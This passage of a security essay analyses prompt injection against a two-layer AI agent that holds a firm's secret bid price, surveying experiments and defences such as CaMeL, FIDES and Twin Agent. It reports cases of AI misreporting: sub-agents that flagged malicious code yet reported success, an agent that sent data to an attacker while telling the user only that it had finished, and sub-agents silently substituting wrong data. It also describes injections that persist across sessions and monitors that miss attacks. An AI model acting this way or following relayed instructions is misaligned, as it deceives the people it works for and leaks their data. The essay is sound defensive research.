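A changed file can also outlast the session. If the strategic layer keeps notes for later sessions, a relayed injection could add instructions to them that would remain after the layer's context is deleted. In an experiment in *CARI* (2026), a planted instruction passed through five newly started coding agents in a row. The agents shared no conversation history, only a file that each one wrote for the next. *CARI* presents this as evidence that such spread is possible and does not estimate how likely each step is.

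### How orchestrators respond to their sub-agents

The strategic layer is an orchestrator with one sub-agent, so experiments on orchestrators bear on premise 3. In an early set of experiments, *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three popular multi-agent frameworks, using models from 2024. A malicious web page got the systems to run an attacker's code in 45 to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Older kinds of injection almost never worked on the same systems.

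The researchers attribute the difference to the request reaching the orchestrator in a sub-agent's account of its work, because the orchestrator trusted its sub-agents. They call this laundering the attacker's request. In several runs, a sub-agent recognised the code as malicious and even wrote warnings into it, but then reported success, and the orchestrator had the code run. So a sub-agent's suspicion protects the orchestrator only if the sub-agent includes it in the report.

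*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the closed loop. An orchestrator had two sub-agents, one that answered questions using a staff database and one that sent emails. The researchers planted instructions in a public part of the database, then had a user with access to the private part ask an ordinary question. In a successful attack, the database agent read the instructions, looked up employees' social security numbers and told the orchestrator to send them on, which it did through the email agent.

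Each of five models ran 3,000 trials. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them, and o4-mini leaked them once.

Naik and colleagues then mixed the models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as both sub-agents, the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 questions, almost as often as with GPT-4.1-mini in every role. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instructions in a way that hid their purpose, so Claude Sonnet 4 did not detect them. With the models swapped, the system leaked once in 84 questions at worst and not at all in most tests. A firm that runs its tactical layer on a cheap model may therefore lose much of the protection it expects from a good model in the strategic layer.

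This setup only partly matches the split, because the database agent could read both the planted text and the private data, so its resistance protected the data directly. For the price to leak from a split agent, the strategic layer has to disclose it, and a capable model may notice that this is odd. The models date from 2025, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones.

Asking a second sub-agent for the same research may not protect the firm from a false or manipulated report. Mao and colleagues tested something similar with newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. They gave one of the four sub-agents in each task a harmful goal. When another sub-agent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful response in 72.0% of cases on average. With the widely used program OpenCode, the figure was 48.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 92.0% for Kimi-K3.

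These percentages apply only to runs in which a contradiction arose. The orchestrator acted on the harmful response despite a contradiction in 760 of 27,826 valid runs, and Kimi-K3 had the lowest score for final harm of any system tested. A language model also scored the runs, although it agreed fairly well with experts on a sample. The result still counts against relying on a second opinion, because the orchestrator often kept its decision even when it had the contradicting evidence.

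Signed messages have a similar limit. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested a system of six agents on models from 2024. On the most vulnerable of three models, attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and 36% when a compromised agent put instructions in its answer. Adding cryptographic signatures and a record of each message's origin cut the 31% to 2.8%. But a hijacked tactical layer would sign its own report, so the signature would confirm where the report came from but not that its contents were harmless.

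Some agents refuse to pass instructions on. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes someone trying to make an agent broadcast planted instructions to others, using methods that included encoded text, text in an image and false claims of authority. The agent decoded or inspected the material and complied with none of it. This case involved one agent and a handful of attempts, so it shows that a model can stop a relayed injection at step 2, but not how often models will.

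### Statements that work like instructions

A report can steer the strategic layer without containing any instructions. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied this with no attacker involved. Agents on long tasks run out of room in their context, so they write a summary and continue from that. Chu looked for summaries that listed a permission the agent did not have, such as an approval that someone had since withdrawn.

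Such false approvals were rare, appearing in 0.1% of summaries from one small open model and 1.3% from another in a test on new tasks, but they affected what the agent did next. Chu repeatedly restarted the agent from the same point, using either the original summary or a version with neutral filler in place of the false approval. Over two sets of tests, the filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set, they fell less, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Chu decided to combine the first two sets only after seeing the results, which makes the combined estimate less reliable.

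For the construction firm, the equivalent would be a report stating that the client has agreed to share budgets with bidders. This is phrased as information, which a report is supposed to contain, so a filter for commands would leave it in. The strategic layer might then include the price in its next brief.

### The two-agent experiment in OpenClaw

The best evidence for the split comes from a lab at the security company Trend Micro. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (March 2026), Cheng and Tsao measured how many known attacks still work after a developer divides an agent in two.

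The attacks came from a public contest in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different texts that had worked in the contest and tried them on a single OpenClaw agent that ran GPT-5-mini and could both read and send email. Of these, 649 (2.83%) succeeded. The researchers then tried those 649 on three other set-ups.

In the two-agent set-ups, a reader agent reads the emails and can only store a summary. An actor agent reads the summary and can send email, but never sees the original messages. The tests also covered structured output, in which the summary has fixed fields for the sender, subject, body summary and any actions to take.

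| Set-up | Successful attacks out of 649 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with structured output | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with structured output | 0 | 0% |

The first row shows 100% because of how the researchers chose the attacks. Models' responses are partly random, so a second run of the same single agent would probably have stopped some of the 649. This may explain part of the improvement in the other rows, but it is unlikely to explain a fall to two successes, which was almost certainly due mostly to the separation. The further fall from two to none is weaker evidence that structured output helps. Even if it added nothing to the two-agent set-up, both successes would have occurred in the runs without it a quarter of the time.

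Some injected content remained in 63.7% of the structured summaries that reached the actor. A program checked the summaries for patterns such as email addresses and typical attack phrases, but let them all pass so that the researchers could count the matches. The figure is approximate, since an email address in a summary can be harmless. If it is about right, the actor read injected content about 413 times and never sent the attacker's message. Cheng and Tsao think the summaries removed the persuasive context that had made the instructions work.

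### Where the match with the split fails

The reader corresponds to the tactical layer and the actor to the strategic layer. In both designs, the part that reads strangers' text lacks the power the attacker most wants, and the other part receives only an account of that text. Several differences affect how far the result applies to the construction firm:

- **What the exposed part can do.** The reader can only store a summary. The tactical layer can browse, use credentials and send data anywhere, so a takeover already gives the attacker a way out.
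- **What the protected part must do.** The actor has to send an email to a stranger, which a careful model may find suspicious. The strategic layer only has to write a brief to its usual partner. On the other hand, the actor can send data out alone, while the strategic layer needs the tactical layer's help.
- **How many tries there are.** The emails pass through the reader once, and nothing returns to it. A hijacked tactical layer sees the next brief and can adjust its next report.
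- **Where the text comes from.** An email arrives in the inbox by itself, whereas a web page first has to appear in the search results.

The number of tries probably matters most. A tactical layer that has seen how the strategic layer responded to one report is better placed than an attacker who must succeed with a single email. Cheng and Tsao did not test this kind of repeated exchange. They also do not report how many legitimate tasks the two-agent set-up completed, so the experiment does not show how much the protection interfered with useful work.

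### What a zero is worth

A test with no successes does not show that the true success rate is zero. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 649 attacks, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.46%. At that rate, an attacker would need about 150 independent tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and planting web pages takes little effort. If we count only the 413 or so cases in which injected content reached the actor, the bound rises to about 0.7%.

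The calculation assumes that the 649 attacks are independent. Contest entries often repeat the same few ideas in different words, so they may carry less information than 649 independent attacks would. The bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the same source.

*OMNI-LEAK* shows that a model can resist an attack with one goal and fail when the goal changes. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all 3,000 attempts to have the social security numbers emailed out, which would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the attack's success rate. In another version of the test, the planted text told the agent to copy the numbers into the public part of the database, and the same model failed once in every 78 to 500 questions, depending on the size of the database.

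Even a low rate can matter when people use an agent all day. Naik and colleagues point out that a leak once in 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes each employee asks one question a day that touches the planted text. Over those five days, the expected number of leaks is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

Success rates also measure different things. *OMNI-LEAK* counts leaks per question, while Cheng and Tsao count successes among attacks that had already worked. Other tests allow several attempts. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for the previous version. If the attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of only about 0.13% per attempt. Comparing the 2.0% with a single-attempt rate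 would considerably understate the model's resistance to attacks.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

The contest's participants wrote all 649 attacks to fool an assistant that could send email itself, not a system with two agents. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to survive a summary, though a determined attacker would study the defence before writing an attack.

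In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from obtaining harmful answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to choose the next text. Against two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions, a standard set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants. On a selected group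 of tests, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, and the automated search succeeded in 69%.

All 12 defences rely on a model to resist or recognise an attack. None separates the part that reads hostile text from the part that holds the private data, so the study gives no reason to doubt that a file is safe on a machine the tactical layer cannot reach. The study is relevant to premise 3, because the strategic layer also relies on a model's judgement when it responds to a report.

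Unlike Nasr and colleagues, who could try a text, see the result and try again, the web attacker cannot see how the firm's strategic layer responds. But an attacker who knows which product the firm uses can build a copy and practise on it. This is easier if the split agent uses a popular program and a public model than if its design is private, though private designs rarely stay secret for long.

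An attack on OpenClaw itself shows that the zero does not hold for every split between agents. In February 2026, the researcher veganmosfet showed in *BrokenClaw Part 2* that a sandboxed OpenClaw sub-agent's summary could lead the main agent to run an attacker's code. The demonstration gives no success rate, and its summaries were free text, so it is closer to the two-agent set-up in the third row of the table than to the structured one in the fourth.

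A similar contrast appeared that summer with Claude Code's automatic mode, in which classifiers approve or block the agent's actions. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside evaluation for Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and found an attack success rate of 0.00%. On 26 August 2026, Johann Rehberger published an attack that was not among the 72. It succeeded in three of five runs, and a variant succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another.

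*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) gives Rehberger's figure as 80%, but this is a very rough estimate, because four successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. The result of zero successes in 720 runs is also uncertain. If all the runs were independent, the upper bound on the true rate would be 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are much alike, and if each scenario counts as only one independent test, there are 72 tests and the upper bound is 4%. Neither bound covers kinds of attack that were not tested.

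### Errors in the scoring

A success rate can also be wrong because the test did not measure what its designers intended. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) examined the code and records of one prompt injection benchmark and found some errors that raised the measured success rate and others that lowered it.

The program placed an attack in the agent's environment only if the attack's label matched one of four exact phrases. The labels of 39 of the 43 attacks did not match, so the agent never had a chance to read those attacks. The benchmark still counted each one as an attempt, an error that could hide weaknesses.

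Another error inflated the success rate. The benchmark recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required that tool. An agent that ignored the attack and ran an ordinary database query could count as hijacked. When Shaw rescored the same records by what the agent did with the tool, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

For one small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 62.8%. Correcting both errors reduced the rate to 0%, even though the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases. Shaw warns against concluding that the model is safe. With 43 attacks, the 95% interval extends to 8.2%, and none of the attacks was adapted to the model.

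Cheng and Tsao's experiment seems to avoid the first error, because injected content survived in most of the reader's summaries. If the reader had dropped all of it, the zero would be little evidence of how the actor responds to planted text. Their contest attacks also had a definite goal, an unauthorised email, which is easier to score than a vague change in behaviour. A test of the closed loop would likewise have to confirm that the planted text reached the strategic layer, then check whether the next brief contained the price, including in disguised form.

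Shaw also checked whether hijacked agents told their users. In tests of GPT-5.6 Terra without defences, one of 43 attacks succeeded. The agent sent the data to the attacker and told the user only that it had finished their task. One case cannot establish a rate, but it means that a firm should not count on its agent to mention a theft.

### Other places to break the loop

The firm can limit the damage from a relayed injection without restricting what a report may contain. If it finishes all research and closes the channel for briefs before the folder opens, the loop stops at step 3, however persuasive the report is.

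Local files are still at risk after the channel is closed. To reduce that risk, the firm can give the strategic layer read-only access to the folder and have it save drafts somewhere else. The operating system then blocks any attempt by the layer to change the spreadsheet. An employee still has to read each draft before using it, because injected instructions could make the layer put a wrong price in it. Discarding the layer's notes at the end of each session keeps any instructions planted in them from carrying over to the next.

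If the channel has to stay open, a check on each brief is the last chance to stop the price from being sent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that examines each task before an agent hands it to a sub-agent, and can block it. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did, because a planted instruction could have compromised it. If something looks wrong, the main agent receives the result with a warning, so it may still read the planted text and has to decide what to do about it.

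The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the contents of files or web pages. This makes it hard for planted text to influence the classifier, but it also means that the classifier might receive a brief containing a figure of €4.2 million without any indication that the figure came from the private folder. In Anthropic's tests of the complete automatic mode, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

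The check on returning results would be harder to apply to a split agent. In Claude Code, the same product runs both agents and records what they do. The construction firm's tactical layer runs on another machine, and an attacker who controls that machine could alter the record before the strategic layer's side reviews it. The firm would need to keep the record somewhere the tactical layer can add entries but not change existing ones.

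## Restricting the report, and what that costs in usefulness

An injection can be relayed only if the report can carry an instruction, so the firm can limit what its strategic layer receives, from nothing to a sentence or two of free text. Tighter limits leave less room for an attacker's words, but they also keep out more of what the tactical layer found. Researchers usually measure this loss as a drop in utility, the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes.

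### Reports the strategic layer never reads

Under the strictest limit, nothing returns to the strategic layer's model. The construction firm would proceed as follows:

1. The strategic layer sends its brief about school renovation contracts.
2. The tactical layer does the research and writes a report.
3. Software on the laptop shows the report to an employee and keeps it out of the strategic layer's context.
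4. The employee works out what the competitors' prices mean for the bid, while the strategic layer drafts the sections that don't depend on them.

The report's wording can't affect the strategic layer unless the employee pastes it in. But the strategic layer can't help with the comparison, which was the purpose of the research.

This restriction makes some tasks impossible. Hu and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, by giving the agent that edits the code no information from the agent that reads the bug report. No planted instruction succeeded, but GPT-5.2 fixed none of the bugs, compared with 61.2% without protection.

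A slightly looser arrangement uses opaque values, which the strategic layer can pass on but not read. The idea comes from Willison's dual-LLM pattern, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) builds it into FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. When the firm's report arrives, software saves it on the laptop and gives the strategic layer only the label "report 1". The strategic layer writes its draft and marks where report 1 belongs, and the software inserts the text when it saves the file for the employee.

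Whether this is enough depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same steps complete it whatever the data are. Attaching a list of competitors fits that definition, but deciding whether to cut the price based on what competitors charge does not, because the strategic layer first needs information from the report.

FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office software, banking, travel booking and Slack. The FIDES paper classifies about 20 of these tasks as data-dependent. With GPT-4o, an agent that could only pass hidden values along completed 38 to 57% of tasks, depending on the setting, compared with 70 to 99% for an unprotected agent. It failed more than the data-dependent tasks because it also couldn't summarise text it wasn't able to read. The full version of FIDES adds a second model, without tools, that can summarise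 this text and store the summary as another hidden value.

### A plan written before the search

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system from 2025, lets untrusted content affect the work, but only within a plan that the agent has already written. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes the mechanism. On the bid it would run like this:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that sends a brief, extracts firms and prices from the report, reads the lowest acceptable price from the spreadsheet and drafts the pricing section.
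2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs prices from a page of prose, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model without tools and stores the answer.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks those records against a policy.

A planted instruction can corrupt a price that the quarantined model extracts, but it can't add a step to the program. The reader records list only staff as permitted readers of the €4.2 million figure from the private folder, so a policy can block any brief containing a value computed from it. This works even if the figure is disguised, because the interpreter follows the computation instead of searching for the number.

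A fixed program can still contain branches. For example, it might request contracts from neighbouring regions if the first report lists fewer than five. The web content then determines which branch runs, and anyone who sees the briefs can tell which one ran. If the program sends a second brief only when a competitor's price is below the firm's own, sending that brief reveals something about the firm's price. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in FIDES, whose guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly but not what an observer infers from its sequence of actions.

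Writing such programs is hard for the small models that a firm might run on a laptop. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL on 15 downloadable models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 24.9% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 59.4% without protection. They also used more than three times as many tokens. One model with 8 billion parameters returned no code 68% of the time.

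### When both layers have fixed plans

Running CaMeL on both layers does not by itself make the pair safe. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each using GPT-5.2 and protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator got details of job applicants from a database agent, summarised them and asked a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction.

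The orchestrator's planning model never read the summary, so its plan did not change. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into the request to the messaging agent, whose own planning model treats requests as trusted. That model added a step to its plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

For the construction firm, the danger is a brief that quotes an earlier report. Suppose the strategic layer's program copies each competitor's name from the first report into a second brief. If the report contains a planted instruction where a name should be, the tactical layer receives that instruction from the strategic layer, which it trusts. Any fixed plan protecting the tactical layer then starts from the attacker's text.

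Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message into an instruction and a set of named values. The instruction may not contain anything derived from a tool's output, and the receiving planner can use the values but not read them. In tests of 949 attacks on each of five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the attacks were probably too weak to test the newest models properly.

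On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Splitting the messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

The guarantee requires the interpreter to track every dependency, but the current interpreter misses some. For example, a value can keep its trusted label even though untrusted data determined whether the program changed it.

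### Answers of a fixed type

To make a decision, the strategic layer can receive a small part of the report in a form that can't hold an instruction. A second model on the laptop, which has no tools, reads the full report. The strategic layer sends this model a question and specifies whether the answer must be yes or no, a number, or a choice from a list. Software blocks any other output, and the strategic layer reads the answer.

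The local layer might ask whether any competitor has charged less than €4.2 million for a comparable school. That figure is secret, so the question has to go to the model on the laptop and never to the tactical layer. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* puts no limit on what the privileged agent may tell the quarantined one. That is safe for secrets only if the quarantined agent can't send data out, so it would not be safe with the tactical layer, which can.

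FIDES combines such answers with two kinds of label, one for whether data is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the stricter label of each kind, so a comparison between the web report and the firm's spreadsheet is both untrusted and private. The agent may then take only the actions that the rules allow for those labels.

Costa and colleagues add the type of the data to its label. A yes-or-no answer derived from a web page is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit, so a rule may let the agent act on it while rejecting a paragraph from the same page.

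Numbers need limits too. A price between zero and €10 million, in steps of €1,000, carries about 13 bits. A list of ten such prices carries about 133 bits, roughly as much as 17 characters of text. A number of unlimited length could encode a whole page, although the strategic layer would have to decode it before the text could do harm. The type-directed design caps the length of lists for this reason.

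The same work tested fixed types on three agents:

| Task | Model | What the privileged agent received | Tasks completed, unprotected and protected | Successful attacks, unprotected and protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | GPT-4o | A list of time slots | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
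| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | Kind of bug, files and line numbers | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The protection did not reduce usefulness where a few numbers or choices captured what mattered. Bug reports lost much of their value because the explanation was in the prose, and the researchers needed considerable testing to find fields that worked even this well. Competitors' prices are like time slots in that a few numbers can capture them, while an account of why a school rejected last year's lowest bid is closer to a bug report because it depends on explanation.

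Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their AgentDojo test of FIDES, so the scores are little evidence of how that feature performs. With hidden values, a second model and the rules in force, GPT-4o completed 41 to 59% of the tasks in each setting. The benchmark counted three successful attacks, but the researchers inspected them and found that none was real.

Flexible planning can also use a lot of tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared versions of both designs for agents that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL added 1.88 times the unprotected agent's token count. FIDES added 29.6 times that count because it called the planner again with the full history at every step.

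### Short hints in free text

Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent allows free text but keeps it short. Its Explore Agent reads the untrusted material but cannot take privileged actions, which are left to a Safe Agent that never sees that material. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews what the Safe Agent has done so far and checks whether the Safe Agent needs more information to choose the right next action. It sends a hint only if something is missing. Because the two agents share most of their context, the hint doesn't have to summarise the whole source.

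Software shortens or blocks any hint over the length limit, which was 200 characters in the AgentDojo test and 100 in the others. A language-model detector then blocks hints that look like injections. In the bug-fixing version, the Safe Agent's standing instructions also describe hints as untrusted background information.

The design depends on an assumption about current models. Hu and colleagues observe that successful attacks on the strongest ones tend to be long, so they expect few to fit in a hint and fewer still to get past the detector as well. They offer no formal guarantee. Their main results were:

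| Test | Model | Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with planted instructions | GPT-5.2 | Unprotected | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | | Two agents, nothing returned | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Unprotected | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance tasks | GPT-5.2 | Unprotected | 95.0% | 10.0% |
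| | | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Unprotected | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL. To save money, the researchers gave it three attempts at writing a working program instead of the usual ten. They put the original figure at about 35%, still far below Twin Agent's 62.9%. Twin Agent's average hides a large drop in completion on the Slack tasks, from 90.5% to 66.7%, because completion rose in the other three settings.

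All the attacks in the table were fixed in advance. For a harder test, Hu and colleagues used an automated search to find hints that might cause the Safe Agent to damage a file. They planted text in the bug reports that told the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints word for word. The Explore Agent did so every time when they tested that step alone. Over complete tasks, at least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

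When the researchers ran those 11 cases five more times each, none of the attacks succeeded, so they conclude that the failures were random. Random successes are still just as useful to an attacker whose page many agents read. The 4.7% isn't an upper limit, because the researchers didn't optimise the attack over whole tasks, which they thought would take too many resources.

The length limit on hints sets the balance between security and utility fairly directly. On 20 of the bugs, longer hints helped the Safe Agent fix more of them, but longer malicious hints also succeeded more often. With limits of 50 or 100 characters, the pair of agents cost about twice as much to run as a single agent.

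The construction firm cannot apply Twin Agent to its two layers as they stand. The Explore Agent sees the Safe Agent's working context, so a tactical layer in that role would see the €4.2 million price. The firm would need a third model on the laptop, with no tools or connection, to read the tactical layer's report and write the hints. A useful hint, at 86 characters, might be "Two firms won 5 of 7 school jobs since 2023; published prices ran from €3.8m to €4.6m."

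The assumption about length may also be weaker for this firm. Hu and colleagues' attackers wanted the Safe Agent to delete or alter a file, which a careful model has reason to question. A request for one more detail to narrow the search fits in 100 characters and looks like ordinary work. Cheong and colleagues used suggestions about as mild in web forms to get agents to disclose private details. A firm that allows hints still needs to check what goes into its briefs.

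### The case for replanning

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mainly from NVIDIA, argues that strict separation keeps agents from adapting as they work, which they need to do to be useful. Their environments change, and they often discover what to do next only by doing the previous step.

One of their examples is an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the request fails because the service has moved to a new address. A useful agent would look up the new address and use it, while an agent with a fixed plan may repeat the failed request until it gives up. The planner could include a branch for this case, but it can't foresee every case, and an attacker may be able to influence which branch runs. Debugging is even harder to plan, because each repair changes what fails next.

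The construction firm's research is similar. If the first report shows that two competitors now bid jointly, the agent should next look up the joint company, but nobody could have included that step in the plan.

Xiang and colleagues think benchmarks hide this problem. They cite a finding from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or its permissions. Most need only a few steps. CaMeL and FIDES may therefore lose more usefulness in open-ended research than they do on AgentDojo. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) supports this view. In its tests, a version of CaMeL used only a fifth as many tokens as an unprotected agent in successful runs, but its successes were concentrated in a few tasks.

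Allowing changes to the plan lets web content influence it. Simple rules often can't tell a reasonable change from a malicious one, because that depends on what the user wanted. Xiang and colleagues therefore accept that a language model has to make some security decisions, but they would show it only narrow, structured input and never the raw page.

In the firm's case, the strategic layer might propose another search. Software would describe the proposal in a few fields: the kind of action, its destination, the part of the user's task it serves and the source that prompted it. A separate model would judge that record without reading the report, and refer unclear cases to an employee.

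No experiment has tested this proposal. The judge's protection also depends on how the software fills in the fields. If a field contains a search query that came from a hostile report, the judge reads the attacker's text. Xiang and colleagues concede that their approach gives up a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make easy attacks fail and successful ones require knowledge and resources.

### What a guarantee is worth

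Defenders of stricter designs answer that the usual comparison with unprotected agents is unfair. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers score protected agents on what they complete without human help. They score unprotected agents as if they needed no supervision, although products such as GitHub Copilot ask for approval before consequential actions.

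Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that agents needed on AgentDojo. An ordinary agent based on o3-mini needed about 48 across all the tasks it completed. Adding labels and rules reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19, with similar completion rates. With no approvals allowed, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%.

Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It shows the planner the labels and rules so that the planner can avoid steps that would need approval. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data once, and may then read and act on that data freely. An employee at the construction firm could read the whole report, endorse it and let the strategic layer work from it. That one decision replaces many small ones but removes the restriction on the report, so protection then depends on the employee noticing a planted instruction.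 The software would have to show the employee the text exactly as the model receives it, including anything a web page hides.

For these figures, Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only in tasks without attacks and assumed that a person would stop any harmful action. People tire of approving requests, so asking them less often probably improves their decisions, but the experiment didn't test that.

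A guarantee also holds up better than a model's judgement against adapted attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues, because new wording can't add a step to a fixed program. A flaw in the software or a badly written rule can still break the guarantee, but a programmer can find and correct those.

Xu and colleagues tested their own design, CapLite, on weak models. The model commits to its list of consequential actions before reading any results. Ordinary code then blocks an action unless the user's request itself states every recipient, amount and destination. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded on any of the 15 models. Under attack, agents using CapLite completed 29.0% of their tasks, compared with 50.2% for unprotected agents.

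However, CapLite doesn't restrict the body of a message. If applied to the strategic layer, it would stop a planted instruction from adding a brief, but it wouldn't necessarily keep the price out of a brief already in the plan.

The stricter designs may lose less utility with better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses with the strongest models, and Costa and colleagues found that FIDES did better with a reasoning model than with GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues saw no such trend in CaMeL's failures among the mostly small models they tested. A firm that keeps its strategic layer on a small local model for privacy should therefore expect to lose more utility than one that uses a leading cloud model.

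For a bid worth millions, a lower completion rate is often better than a higher risk of leaking the price, because an employee can finish a task that the agent abandons but can't undo a leak once a rival has read the price.

### A correctly typed answer can be false

A price field accepts both €3.6 million and €4.3 million, so a report with a false price passes every check on its type, whether the trade directory listed that price or a hijacked tactical layer invented it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* excludes misinformation from what it protects against. Costa and colleagues note that planted text can also make their second model return an empty summary.

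Xiang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet of flowers. The agent looks up the price on the web, where planted text supplies a larger amount. CaMeL's rule for the payment tool in AgentDojo would allow the transfer because it checks where the recipient's name came from but not where the amount did.

An agent can report false answers even when no one is attacking it. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw sub-agents return data for a similar machine or period when they couldn't find the data requested. The parent agent had written its program in advance, so it sometimes continued without detecting the substitution. Similarly, the firm's tactical layer could fill fields meant for recent school contracts with prices from 2019 or prices for hospitals.

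More specific fields help with such mistakes. The form can require a date, a region, a building type and the page address for every price, and software can reject entries outside the range the brief asked for. Xiang and colleagues suggest having a model write a small checking program for each retrieval. For a company's quarterly revenue, for example, the program would accept only a number from the correct table cell and ignore the surrounding prose.

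Such a program shows that the number was on the page, but an attacker who controls the page can put a false number in a well-formed table. To guard against that, the firm has to restrict its sources, either by accepting prices only from the official register of public contracts or by requiring two sources with different owners. Either rule would exclude some genuine findings, because many private contracts appear in no register.

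### Choosing restrictions for web research

Web research often produces text that nobody could have specified in advance, which is the hardest case for all these designs. But a single question about competitors usually has parts that need different treatment:

| What the firm wants to know | What the strategic layer could receive | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a particular rival has won a school contract | Yes or no | The terms of the contract |
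| What competitors have charged | Prices within a set range, with year and region | Why a price was high or low |
| Which firms might bid | Labels such as "competitor 3", with the names inserted later | Anything it could infer from a name |
| Why a rival won the last contract | A short hint, or nothing | Most of the explanation |

The employee can read the full report in every case. For the first three rows, the strategic layer can use the price without reading any web text. If the firm has a list of known contractors, the tactical layer can report a choice from that list, and only unfamiliar firms need labels.

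The case in the last row has no good solution as long as the strategic layer has both the private files and a way to send briefs. A 100-character hint may leave out the reason that matters, and a full explanation may contain an instruction. The firm can let the employee do this part of the reasoning, or close the channel for briefs before the strategic layer reads the explanation.

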